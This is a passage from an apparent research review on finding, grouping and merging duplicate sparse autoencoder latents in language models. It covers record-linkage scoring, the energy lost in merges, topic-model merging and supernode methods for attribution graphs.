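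Two latents with little in common can be identified as siblings through their similarity to a shared parent, but a fixed similarity threshold is unreliable because smaller children score lower. With n equal children, each child's similarity to the parent is 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four children and 0.32 for ten. If one child takes 90% of the parent's squared activation and the other 10%, they score 0.95 and 0.32, so a threshold of 0.5 would find only the larger one. It is safer to check whether nearly all of the child's activation falls on tokens where the parent also fires, which is true of a child of any size.

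Another test is to add directions instead of removing them, as Zhang and Wang did for "the" and "whose". This shows whether the difference between two close directions affects the output.

### Labels

Labels would be good evidence if copies of a latent always received the same label and different latents received different ones. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how often a latent gets the same label each time it is labelled. They had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent in a sample from GPT-2's SAEs five times, using a different random selection of the text that activated it each time.

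| Method | Identical descriptions | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, shown passages with the active words marked | 0.0% | 139 characters |
| Free text, shown a list of tokens and activations | 12.2% | 55 characters |
| Structured language | 33.6% | 41 characters |

The structured language describes a latent by combining patterns, which can be exact strings, words in any of their forms, or categories such as colours. A description can also specify a context, such as politics. Boggust and colleagues found these descriptions about as accurate as free-text ones. In one of their examples, two latents from different layers of Gemma 2 both fire on the token "Advertisement". Their free-text labels were "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", but their structured labels were identical.

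Long sentences can mean the same thing in different words, so exact repetition is a harsh test for them. But even the structured descriptions of the same latent differed about two-thirds of the time. One reason is that the language allows several correct descriptions of one pattern. For example, it doesn't specify whether the string "fruit" also covers "Fruit", so the model sometimes listed both and sometimes only one.

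The opposite problem is a label collision, in which different latents receive nearly the same label. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for collisions among 2,000 latents from an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. It took the 10% of pairs with the least similar decoder directions and measured what share of them were also among the 10% of pairs with the most similar labels. If labels and directions were unrelated, the share would be 10%. It was 15.9% for the default labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents, so pairs with very different directions were more likely than average to have very similar labels. The share was 6.7% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7% for labels by SAEExplainer, a model that He and colleagues trained for the task.

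In one example, Neuronpedia described a latent as "technical terms related to" web development and another as "technical terms related to" databases. SAEExplainer described the first as HTML and CSS elements and the second as code for filling and migrating databases. Some pairs counted as collisions may be reasonable, since latents with very different directions can still have related meanings.

SAEExplainer's low collision rate partly results from its design. It takes the decoder direction itself as input and is trained to turn it into a description, so very different directions are likely to get different labels. For the same reason, its labels are a poor independent check on decoder similarity.

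A label can also be wrong even when it is consistent and distinctive. Ait Hou and Hwa describe a GPT-2 latent that Neuronpedia labels "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It fires on 47.5% of all inputs in their data and responds to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "win", without distinguishing their senses. Matching by label could pair it with a latent that actually responds to words about loudness.

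### Combining the evidence

The Fellegi-Sunter model adds up evidence from several fields. A literature search found no published use of record linkage on SAE latents, so every probability in the following example is invented. As before, m is the probability that a field agrees for a matching pair, and u is that probability for a non-matching pair.

| Field | Counts as agreement | m | u | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
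|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder | 0.7 or more | 0.90 | 0.01 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Activation | 0.5 or more | 0.80 | 0.005 | +7.3 | −2.3 |
| Causal | 0.5 or more | 0.75 | 0.002 | +8.6 | −2.0 |
| Label | A judge finds the same meaning | 0.60 | 0.05 | +3.6 | −1.2 |

If one pair in 10,000 matches, the starting point is −13.3 bits. Suppose the judge accepts the labels in each of three cases:

| Pair | Decoder | Activation | Causal | Label | Total | Match probability |
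|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | +6.5 | +7.3 | +8.6 | +3.6 | +12.7 | 0.9998 |
| Parent and one of two equal children | +6.5 | +7.3 | +8.6 | +3.6 | +12.7 | 0.9998 |
| Two siblings | +6.5 | −2.3 | −2.0 | +3.6 | −7.5 | 0.005 |

The model can't distinguish a copy from a child because it counts both 0.71 and 1 as agreement. More levels of agreement would help. The siblings are a harder problem because the model counts their separate firing as evidence against a match, even though a split causes siblings to fire separately.

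The probabilities are also far too extreme, because the model treats agreement on activation and agreement on causal effect as independent, which the factorization rules out. If F is linear, causal similarity can reach 0.5 only when activation similarity does. Agreement on activation therefore adds no information about a pair that agrees on causal effect, and the model counts 7.3 bits too many. Without them, the total for exact copies falls from 12.7 to 5.3 bits, and the match probability falls from 0.9998 to 0.98. For the siblings, disagreement on activation guarantees disagreement on causal effect, so the extra −2.0 bits should not count against them.

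Labels also aren't independent evidence, since they largely repeat the activation evidence. Suppose that labels match in 50% of the non-matching pairs that agree on the other three fields, instead of the 5% assumed above, and still match in 60% of matching pairs. The label's weight then falls from 3.6 bits to 0.3, and the probability for exact copies falls to 0.80. Adding encoder similarity as a fifth field would probably make the double counting worse, because encoder and decoder matches often agreed in *Resurrecting the Salmon*.

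Forcing each latent to have at most one match would not solve the problem, because it would link the parent in the small dictionary to one child in the large dictionary and leave the other child unmatched. McVeigh and colleagues note that Fellegi and Sunter's original rule has no such restriction, and that Matthew Jaro proposed a way to add one in 1989. The restriction makes sense when each person appears once in each of two files.

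It would be better to estimate the probability of each whole pattern of agreement from pairs that people have judged, which avoids assuming that the fields are independent. Four yes-or-no fields give 16 patterns, but four of these cannot occur if causal agreement requires activation agreement, which leaves 12 probabilities to estimate for each type of pair. The judges would need more than two categories, such as copies, parent and child, siblings, and unrelated latents. If two latents had similar directions and labels but fired separately, that would then be evidence that they are siblings, whereas the two-class model treats them as a probable non-match.

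## How can matching latents be grouped and merged, and what does merging lose?

A dictionary of 65,536 latents contains about 2.1 billion pairs, so a rule that wrongly matches one pair in a million produces about 2,100 false links. If 2% of the latents have one duplicate each, which is within the range Zhang and Wang found, there are about 650 true pairs, and false links would outnumber true ones by more than three to one.

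Grouping by connected components can make these errors worse. If false links fall at random, most groups stay small when one in a million pairs of latents is falsely linked. At one in 33,000 pairs, each latent has two false links on average, and about 80% of the dictionary ends up in a single group.

### Finding candidate pairs

Comparing decoder directions takes little compute, even at this scale. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, compute the cosines between all 65,536 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B every five training steps. The full table of cosines would take 17 GB at four bytes per number, so they compute it in chunks of 8,192 latents and keep only each latent's nearest neighbour.

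Other comparisons take much more computation. Causal similarity requires extra runs of the language model, and comparing labels requires a judge. If a judge model charged a tenth of a cent per pair, comparing every pair of labels would cost $2.1 million. Nearest-neighbour search on decoder directions can therefore serve as blocking. Keeping each latent's ten nearest neighbours leaves at most 655,360 pairs, or 0.03% of the total, which would cost about $655 to judge.

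This search misses some true matches. In a set of 50 copies, each latent has 49 true matches, but the search keeps only ten. A similarity cutoff avoids that problem but misses pairs such as "capital L" and "lowercase l", whose cosine was 0.5 in the earlier example.

A concept can also have two different directions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) analyses a setting in which each of n concepts has one direction for one type of input, such as images, and another for a second type, such as text. It proves that, as the concepts become rarer, the best dictionary contains both directions for every concept, provided it has room for 2n latents. If the two directions for "dog" are far apart, a search by direction will not find the pair. Their labels might still match, so it would make sense to run a second blocking pass on labels, as record linkage often blocks on several fields in turn.

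### Chains of similar latents

Suppose a dictionary has latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square". The directions for "blue" and "square" are at right angles, and the direction for "blue square" is an equal mix of the two, so its cosine with each is 0.71. With a threshold of 0.7, "blue square" matches both "blue" and "square", although those two don't match each other.

Greedy deduplication is a simple alternative to clustering. It goes through the latents in some order, such as most to least active, and drops any latent that is too similar to one it has already kept. Which of these three latents it keeps depends on that order.

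| Method | Result at a threshold of 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Connected components | All three in one group |
| Complete linkage | "blue square" joins either "blue" or "square", and the other stays alone |
| Greedy deduplication, starting with "blue" | Keeps "blue" and "square" |
| Greedy deduplication, starting with "blue square" | Keeps only "blue square" |

Keeping "blue" and "square" does little harm because together they can still describe a blue square, but keeping only "blue square" makes it impossible to tell a blue circle from a red square. None of the methods records "blue square" as a composition of the other two.

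Latents like "blue square" also appear in trained dictionaries. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and found that some latents in the larger SAE had high decoder similarity to several latents in the smaller one. They suggest that these latents are mixtures or compositions of the smaller SAE's latents.

A stricter threshold limits how far the latents in a chain can drift apart. If two latents each have a cosine of at least t with a third, their cosine with each other is at least 2t² − 1. This minimum is 0.62 when t is 0.9, but −0.02 when t is 0.7. Longer chains can drift further, and even when t is 0.9, the first and last latents in a chain of five can be orthogonal.

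Comparisons between dictionaries often avoid long chains by matching each latent only to its nearest counterpart. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with a threshold of 0.7, and several latents may share one counterpart. Two latents that share a counterpart can still be at right angles to each other, as "blue" and "square" would be if both matched "blue square" in another dictionary.

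Some chains follow the shape of a real feature. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that Mistral-7B represents the months in a ring, in calendar order. When they moved an activation around the ring, the model's predictions about months changed. If a dictionary had twelve latents evenly spaced around such a ring, neighbouring months would have a cosine of 0.87. Connected components would therefore join all twelve, even though January and July would point in opposite directions. Complete linkage at 0.7 would allow groups of at most two months. Grouping all twelve months is sensible here, but no single direction can represent the group.

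### What a single direction loses

Merging two latents means replacing their decoder directions with a single direction. We can measure what merging loses in terms of each latent's energy, defined as its average squared activation. Because decoder directions have length 1, a latent's energy is also the average squared length of its contribution to the reconstruction.

Take two latents with equal energy that never fire together, and let c be the cosine between their directions, with c at least 0. The best replacement points halfway between them and has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each. When either original would have fired at strength f, the replacement can write only the part of that contribution that lies along its own direction. The squared length of the missing part is

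f² × (1 − (1 + c)/2) = f² × (1 − c)/2

Merging therefore loses (1 − c)/2 of the energy, which is 15% at a cosine of 0.7 and 5% at 0.9. Merging "capital L" with "lowercase l" loses 25%, which is the part that distinguishes capital from lowercase.

If two latents always fire in the same proportion, the result is very different. Their combined contribution always points the same way, so one latent can write it perfectly, even if the two original directions are at right angles. Most pairs fall between these extremes. Let a be the activation similarity of two latents with equal energy. The energy of their combined contribution along the halfway direction is then proportional to (1 + c)(1 + a), and the energy at right angles to it is proportional to (1 − c)(1 − a). These add up to 2(1 + ac), which agrees with the formula that Suvorikova and colleagues give for the energy of summed latents. The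 fraction lost is

(1 − c)(1 − a) / (2(1 + ac))

| Cosine between directions | Never fire together (a = 0) | a = 0.5 | Always fire in proportion (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 5.6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |

The last column shows why a low loss does not prove that two latents are the same feature. Suppose a researcher tests a merge only on French contracts, where the "French text" latent always fires at 2 and the "legal language" latent at 3. The merge loses nothing on those documents, but on an English contract the merged latent would add French to the reconstruction. The test text has to include cases where one latent could fire without the other.

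The average loss can also be low when a rare latent loses much of its energy. Suppose two latents never fire together and have a cosine of 0.7, but one has 90% of their combined energy. The best single direction lies close to the dominant latent's and loses only 4.8% of the total energy, but the rarer latent loses 45% of its own. An auditor looking for rare behaviour would care more about the second figure.

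A merge that keeps most of the latents' energy can still remove their effect on the output. In the earlier example, two directions with opposite effects had a cosine of 0.98. If those latents never fire together, merging them into the direction halfway between them loses only 1% of their energy. But that direction contains only the large component they share, which has no effect on the output, so the merge removes their entire effect.

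No single direction represents the ring of months well. The average of twelve evenly spaced directions is zero. If all twelve latents have equal energy, a single latent can capture at most a quarter of the total, because its activation cannot be negative. Real month latents probably also share a general "month" component, since Dalili and Mahdavi's ring appears after they subtract the average for each sentence. Averaging those latents would still show that a word names a month, but not which one.

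Dalili and Mahdavi also show why such a feature takes up so many latents. For a two-dimensional feature with only one latent active at a time, halving the permitted error doubles their lower bound on the number of latents. In the Mistral-7B SAE, they selected 77 latents that respond to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the activation of the 77, so an inventory that kept only those 12 would omit most of that activation.

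### Deleting, averaging or keeping the members

After grouping latents, we can delete all but one, replace the group with a single direction, or keep them all under one group identifier. The table shows how much energy each option loses for two latents that have equal energy and never fire together.

| Treatment | Cosine 0.7 | Cosine 0.9 | Cosine 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one and change nothing else | 50% | 50% | 50% |
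| Delete one and let the other fire in its place | 25.5% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Replace both with the halfway direction | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Keep both under one identifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Even with identical directions, deleting a latent loses half the energy unless the survivor takes over its activations. To do that, the survivor must fire in both latents' contexts, and averaging the two encoders may not achieve this. Suppose each encoder gives 3 in its own latent's context and 0 in the other's, and both latents have a bias of −2. Each latent then fires at 1 in its own context. The averaged encoder gives only 1.5 in each context, which is too low to overcome the bias, so the merged latent doesn't fire in either. Running both original encoders and combining their outputs is safer, but it shortens the list of latents without saving any encoder computation.

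A limited literature search found no study that merged latents in a trained dictionary and then measured the language model's loss. The closest evidence comes from Leask and colleagues, who moved latents between GPT-2 SAEs of different sizes. When they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, latents whose cosine similarity to the existing ones was below 0.7 tended to reduce the reconstruction error. More similar latents tended to increase it, because they duplicated what an existing latent already added to the reconstruction. In the toy example, adding a full copy of the legal-language latent would make the SAE write 6.0 along that direction instead of 3.0.

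They therefore swapped similar latents in groups, replacing those in the smaller SAE with their counterparts from the larger one. The SAEs ranged from 768 to 12,288 latents, and the swaps improved reconstruction on average. Reversing a swap replaces a group of the larger SAE's latents with similar ones from the smaller SAE, much as a merge would, so merging should make reconstruction worse on average. The size of the loss could be quite different, though, because the smaller SAE's latents were trained rather than averaged.

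Jin and colleagues provide indirect evidence that indiscriminate merging is harmful. Their training method penalizes similarity in direction only between each latent and its nearest neighbour. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of latents, absorption fell sharply but reconstruction became much worse.

For steering, the best choice depends on whether the goal is to add a feature or remove it. If two directions have a cosine of 0.7, a push of 1 along one of them also moves the activation by 0.7 along the other. The same push along the halfway direction moves it by 0.92 along both. Averaging therefore makes it harder to steer towards one latent's meaning without the other's. Removing a feature requires switching off every latent that carries it, so a group identifier with a full list of members is more useful. If an entry is deleted from the inventory, the information remains in the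 language model, but an analyst no longer knows to look for it.

Removing or merging latents can also cause problems with labels. Deleting the "he or she" latent as a duplicate of "they" leaves a label that does not mention singular pronouns. A merged latent needs a new label, but if one of the originals usually fires more strongly, most of the strongest examples will come from that one, and a label based on them may not describe the others. If the latents are grouped without being merged, the group can have a broad label, such as "third-person pronouns", while each member keeps its own.

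A group identifier might also help in search. In *From Tokens to Concepts*, Zong, Vast and colleagues (2026) built a search system that represents queries and documents by 65,536 SAE latents instead of words. They found two latents for cooking methods that shared many words, and four for the financial sense of "bank". If a query activated only one cooking latent and a relevant document activated only the other, those latents would contribute nothing to the match. Comparing group identifiers would fix this without changing the SAE, although Zong and colleagues did not try it.

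### Merging latents into topics

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, merged latents on a large scale, with the aim of summarizing collections of documents. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents on document embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole text, and then reduced the latents to between 50 and 500 topics. The SAE itself stays unchanged, and the merging has four steps:

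1. For each latent, learn a probability distribution over 5,000 words. The distributions are chosen so that the latents active on a document predict the words in it, with a separate background distribution to account for words that are common everywhere.
2. Keep each latent's most probable words, up to a total probability of 90%, and average their word vectors, weighted by probability. This gives one vector per latent.
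3. Sort these vectors into the chosen number of groups by k-means clustering, which repeatedly assigns each vector to the group with the nearest average and then updates the averages.
4. Merge the word distributions within each group.

The last step weights each latent by P(latent), its average share of activation across the documents:

P(word | topic) = Σ P(word | latent) × P(latent) / Σ P(latent)

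Both sums run over the latents in the topic. Suppose one latent has a 3% share and gives "court" a probability of 0.10, while another has a 1% share and gives it 0.02. The merged topic gives "court" a probability of (0.03 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.02)/0.04, or 0.08.

Girrbach and Akata compared the topics with those of eight other topic models on five text collections. In one test, a language model saw five of a topic's top words and one word from another topic, and had to pick out the one that didn't belong. Random guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. In another test, the language model rated from 0 to 100 how well a topic's top 20 words belonged together.

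| Number of topics | Intruder found, merged latents | Intruder found, best other model | Rating, merged latents | Rating, best other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54.3% | 44.6% | 77.3 | 70.2 |
| 500 | 40.5% | 31.8% | 71.2 | 59.6 |

The merged latents also came second in how much the topics differed from one another. These results show that merging can produce coherent topics, but we can learn little from them about duplicates, because with 50 topics, each contains about 61 latents on average, far more than the number of near-copies most latents have. Girrbach and Akata compared their method with other topic models but not with other ways of grouping the same latents, so the scores do not show how much the clustering step contributed.

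On image collections, Girrbach and Akata found that some latents represent concepts that are hard to put into words and become associated with common words instead. Grouping by words could therefore put two such latents in the same topic even if they respond to different visual patterns. Since each topic keeps a list of its original latents, a user can at least look for such mistakes and undo them.

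### Groups of latents for parts of speech

Another way to build a group is to start from a known category, as Bondielli and colleagues did for parts of speech. They trained a classifier for each category, using a penalty that pushes most latents' weights to zero. They then added latents in order of weight until the group covered 95% of the category's words. Coordinating conjunctions, such as "and", needed 4 latents. Prepositions and similar words needed 16, nouns 34 and adjectives about 80. The sizes also varied by layer. Near the start of the model, for example, prepositions needed 71.

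The groups worked on new text, where at least one latent in the noun group fired on 95% of nouns, but they also fired on many words outside their categories. The average noun activated latents from 2.8 of the 17 groups, and the average interjection activated latents from 9.9. In simple test sentences such as "I see the dog", the groups detected the right category 94% of the time, but only 19% of their detections were correct.

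This is partly because a group counts as active when any of its members fires, so the members' errors add up. If each of 34 noun latents fired by mistake on 1% of other words, independently of the rest, at least one would fire on 29% of them. A merged "noun" entry that used the same rule would have the same problem. The classifier that used all the selected latents did much better because it could give each latent its own weight for each part of speech. Averaging the latents in a group would make those separate weights impossible.

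Some of the selected latents responded to the first token of the text rather than to part of speech. In the original sentences, that token was always a pronoun. When Bondielli and colleagues put "1." in front of sentences beginning with "I", several latents that had fired on "I" fired on the number instead. A similar coincidence in the text used to build an inventory could put an unrelated latent in a group.

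Parts of speech also show that groups may need to overlap. Nouns and verbs, for example, overlap partly because words such as "drink" can be either. K-means, connected components and complete linkage put each latent in exactly one group, so they cannot produce overlapping groups. An inventory that stores a list of members for each group can include the same latent under both "noun" and "verb".

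## How are features grouped when explaining a single behaviour?

To explain one output of a language model, researchers only need to group the latents that helped produce it. For example, a model that completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" first identifies the state as Texas and then identifies its capital. Many latents take part in each step, so researchers have to combine them into a few groups to make the explanation readable.

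### Attribution graphs and supernodes

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model computed one output from one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds one by replacing the layers that contain the model's neurons with a transcoder. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the likely next tokens and the transcoder's errors. The edge from one node to another shows how much the first adds to the second on this prompt. The method keeps the model's attention fixed so that these contributions add up, but the graph therefore can't show why the model attended to some tokens and not others.

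Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers therefore sort the nodes by hand into groups with similar roles, called supernodes. For the Dallas prompt, these include "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". A "say Austin" latent makes "Austin" more likely as the next token, while an "Austin" latent responds to the city in the text. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that annotating one graph can take one or two hours.

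Supernodes are a form of canonicalization for one task. On the Dallas prompt, latents for Oklahoma, Louisiana and Arkansas can be grouped as neighbouring states, while latents for Texas need a separate group. If the prompt is about Tulsa instead, the Oklahoma latents need their own group and the Texas latents can join the neighbouring states.

Grouping also adds up attribution that is split across duplicate latents. If three Texas latents add 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6 to the score for "Austin", their supernode adds 2.7. But if one member adds 2.0 and another subtracts 1.8, the total is only 0.2, which hides two strong effects.

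### Comparing inputs and outputs

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group nodes automatically by what activates them and what they do to the output. They tested the method on the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, although it could also use latents. For each neuron in each prompt's graph, ADAG calculates two lists of numbers:

- The input attribution estimates how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token of the prompt.
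- The output contribution estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each of the five likeliest next tokens.

ADAG compares two neurons by the cosine between their input lists, a, and the cosine between their output lists, c. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ac / (a + c)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" (a = 0.9) but affect the output differently (c = 0.1). The harmonic mean gives a similarity of 0.18, while an ordinary average would give 0.5. If c is negative, the similarity is 0. ADAG averages the result over all prompts whose graphs contain both neurons. If the two never appear together, their similarity is 0.

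Spectral clustering then groups the neurons by similarity. It treats the similarities as links in a network, gives each neuron coordinates that place strongly linked neurons close together, and runs k-means on the coordinates. The researcher chooses the number of groups. A normalized version scales down the links of well-connected neurons, which helps keep the groups similar in size.

Arora and colleagues compared nine variants on a set of prompts about capitals. In the table, size variation is the standard deviation of group sizes divided by their mean. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when neurons resemble their own group more than the next nearest group. Two neurons in the same group form an opposing pair if their effects on every candidate output have opposite signs.

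| Method | Size variation, 64 groups | Silhouette, 64 groups | Opposing pairs, 16 groups | Opposing pairs, 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalized | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean with negatives set to 0, normalized | 0.40 | 0.14 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary mean rescaled to 0–1, normalized | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Harmonic mean, not normalized | 3.05 | 0.20 | 1.3% | 11.7% |
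| Ordinary mean with negatives set to 0, not normalized | 2.04 | 0.27 | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary mean rescaled to 0–1, not normalized | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| K-means on the combined lists | 4.16 | 0.02 | 14.4% | 10.3% |
| Hierarchical clustering on the combined lists | 5.18 | −0.05 | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on the combined lists | 7.12 | −0.18 | 20.2% | 22.5% |

The harmonic mean alone doesn't keep opposing neurons apart. With 64 groups and no normalization, 11.7% of pairs were opposing, probably because a few very large groups contained neurons with little in common. The silhouette scores are weak evidence that the groups are right, because they are low and come from the same lists ADAG uses for clustering.

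Switching groups off gives more direct evidence. On the Dallas prompt, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%. Both changes fit the labels, although switching off most of the other groups had little effect. The "Dallas Texas" label suggests that ADAG grouped the city and the state together, while an earlier hand-made grouping of the same circuit had separated them.

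### Comparing the contexts that activate each latent

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each latent by the contexts in which it fires most strongly. The method takes up to 500 token positions and weights each by its share of the latent's total activation across them. It represents each position by the language model's activation vector there. These vectors lie in a common space, so latents from different layers can be compared.

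The distance between two latents is the least work needed to turn one set of weighted positions into the other:

D(i, j) = minimum of Σ πₚq × Cₚq

Here Cₚq is the distance between position p of latent i and position q of latent j, and πₚq is the weight moved from p to q. The amounts moved from or to each position must add up to the latent's weight at that position. Suppose one latent has half its weight at 0 on a line and half at 10, while another has all its weight at 5. Their average positions are the same, but all the weight has to move 5 units, so the distance between the latents is 5.

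Two latents can be close if they fire on similar tokens, even if they never fire on the same ones. The method could therefore find siblings that divide one feature between them, which have an activation similarity of 0. But it ignores what a latent writes, so two latents that fire in the same contexts would have a distance of 0 even if one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it.

Cao and colleagues first tested the distance by matching latents between layers, and compared it with two methods that use decoder directions. For each of 100 latents in a later layer, each method picked the nearest latent in an earlier layer, and a language model judged whether descriptions of the two were similar. The table shows the results.

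| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Decoder cosine | Decoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

The advantage is large only for Gemma, whose SAEs were trained on each layer's separate MLP output. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on the residual stream, the running total that all layers add to. A direction can persist there from one layer to the next, so decoder comparisons probably work better for GPT-2.

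Most of the gain seems to come from using contexts rather than from optimal transport itself. Replacing each set of positions with its weighted average gave 55.2% for Gemma's layers 12 and 13, and 39.6% for layers 12 and 25, which is better than the full method. The judge's descriptions also came from activating text, which favours methods that compare such text. When Cao and colleagues substituted the matched latents into the model, its prediction loss differed little between methods. For Gemma's layers 12 and 13, it was 2.74784 with optimal transport and 2.74774 with decoder cosine.

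To form supernodes, the method calculates the optimal transport distance between every pair of nodes, then applies agglomerative clustering until it reaches a chosen number of groups. Cao and colleagues reduced 50 nodes to five groups on each of 200 prompts. A language model described each group from some of its members, then tried to pick out the others from a mixed list. For Gemma, it was right 60.5% of the time with optimal transport groups, compared with 51.9% for decoder cosine groups and 58.2% for groups that a language model had formed. Guessing would give about 50%, because a full test contained three members and three outsiders. For GPT-2, optimal transport and decoder cosine both scored about 69%.

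On the Dallas prompt, Cao and colleagues reduced 50 latents to seven supernodes and found them similar to a hand-made grouping on Neuronpedia.

### Grouping by role and name

Probe prompting, the method in Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tests each latent on a few extra prompts about the same concepts. For the Dallas prompt, a language model wrote five, including "The capital city of Texas is Austin" and "A state in the United States is Texas". Fixed rules then assign each latent one of four roles according to where it fires:

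- A dictionary latent fires most strongly on the same content word each time, such as "Texas".
- A concept latent fires on several related content words.
- A relationship latent fires across much of the prompt.
- A say-X latent, found only from layer 7 onwards, fires on function words such as "is" near a particular content word.

The latent's name comes from the content word, and latents with the same role and name form a supernode. One latent fired on "is" at the end of the Dallas prompt, so it looked like a detector for that word. On the other prompts it also fired on "the" and "as", often just before "capital", so the rules placed it in "Say (capital)". The rules determine the number of groups, but Birardi and Paulo set the thresholds by hand on pilot examples. Moving any of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the roles of at most 1.5% of latents.

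The method put 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 latents into eight supernodes. These groups carried 53% of the influence from the prompt to the output, compared with 30% for a hand-made grouping of about 20 latents in five supernodes. The higher figure is only weak evidence that the groups are better, because including more latents tends to raise it.

A swap test is more informative. Birardi and Paulo tested whether they could make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about the other 49 states. They suppressed the latents for each prompt's own city, state and capital, and amplified the groups from the Dallas prompt. They tried all seven combinations of city, state and capital groups, and searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. At least one combination produced "Austin" for 40 states with the automatic groups and for 38 with the hand-made ones. When they shuffled the names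 of the hand-made groups, so that each combination selected the wrong latents, the 38 fell to zero.

Amplifying the 100 most influential latents worked for only six states, but that method had one combination to try instead of seven. Counting each combination separately, the success rates were 30.1% for the automatic groups, 26.2% for the hand-made groups and 12.2% for the 100 latents. The automatic groups therefore did better than a simple ranking by influence, but by a smaller margin than in the count of states, which was 40 against six. The automatic groups also amplified about 97 latents per attempt, while the hand-made groups used four.

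Results outside the Dallas example varied by subject. With the best combination for each pair, swaps worked for 72.8% of pairs of states, 77.8% of pairs of book characters and 18.9% of pairs of paintings. Random sets of latents worked for at most 7.6% of pairs in any of the four subjects tested.

### Asking a language model to form the groups

Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to do what a human annotator does. It first described each latent from five text examples and the tokens that the latent promotes or suppresses. It then formed supernodes in three steps:

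1. It read the descriptions of the 50 most influential latents and proposed named groups.
2. It assigned the remaining latents in batches of 50, usually to an existing group or to none.
3. It reviewed the result, merging equivalent groups, moving misplaced latents and dropping irrelevant groups.

At each step, the model's input also included the prompt and its three most likely continuations. The instructions were to keep "Texas", "say Texas" and "suppress Texas" separate, and to leave out latents for grammar and punctuation unless the prompt was about them. Annotating a graph with 40 to 80 latents cost about five cents.

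On 15 graphs with hand-made groups, a judge model was given a group's description and had to pick which one of ten latent descriptions belonged to a member of that group. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours groups made by comparing descriptions. When the judge had to identify text that activated the group's members, the two kinds of group scored almost the same, at 81.8% and 81.7%.

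Patel and colleagues then tested the method on 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about states and half about countries. The method found a supernode for the intermediate place, such as Texas, in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable latents that the method had missed. Suppressing the intermediate supernodes generally made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

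Patel and colleagues also repeated the test with neurons in place of transcoder latents. The method placed 60.2% of latents in supernodes but only 21.6% of neurons, and they suggest that many neurons don't represent a clear concept. However, the neuron graphs were larger, with about 148 neurons each compared with 45 latents. The method grouped similar numbers per graph, about 32 neurons and 27 latents, so some of the gap in percentages may come from including less influential neurons.

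Addition was much harder. Earlier research found that language models add numbers along two parallel paths, one for the exact last digit and one for the approximate size of the answer. On about 200 addition prompts, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that referred to an arithmetic mechanism. Most names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt. Even so, on a sample of 20 graphs, the judge picked the right member from ten options 87% of the time, so groups can be easy to recognize without explaining how the model works.

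### What counts as the same

The four methods would group some pairs of nodes differently. Suppose two latents fire at the end of the Dallas prompt, and one promotes "Austin" while the other suppresses it. ADAG would separate them, as would a language model following its instructions. Optimal transport could group them together. Probe prompting could too, because its rules are based on where a latent fires rather than its effect on the output.

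| Method | Two nodes are the same if | Number of groups | Main test of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | the same prompt tokens activate them and they affect the same outputs | Chosen by the researcher | Opposing pairs; switching groups off |
| Optimal transport | they fire most strongly in similar contexts | Chosen by the researcher | Recognizing members from a description |
| Probe prompting | they have the same role and name on related prompts | Set by the rules | Swapping one answer for another |
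| Language-model annotation | their descriptions play the same part in explaining this prompt | Chosen by the language model | Recognizing members and text; finding the intermediate step |

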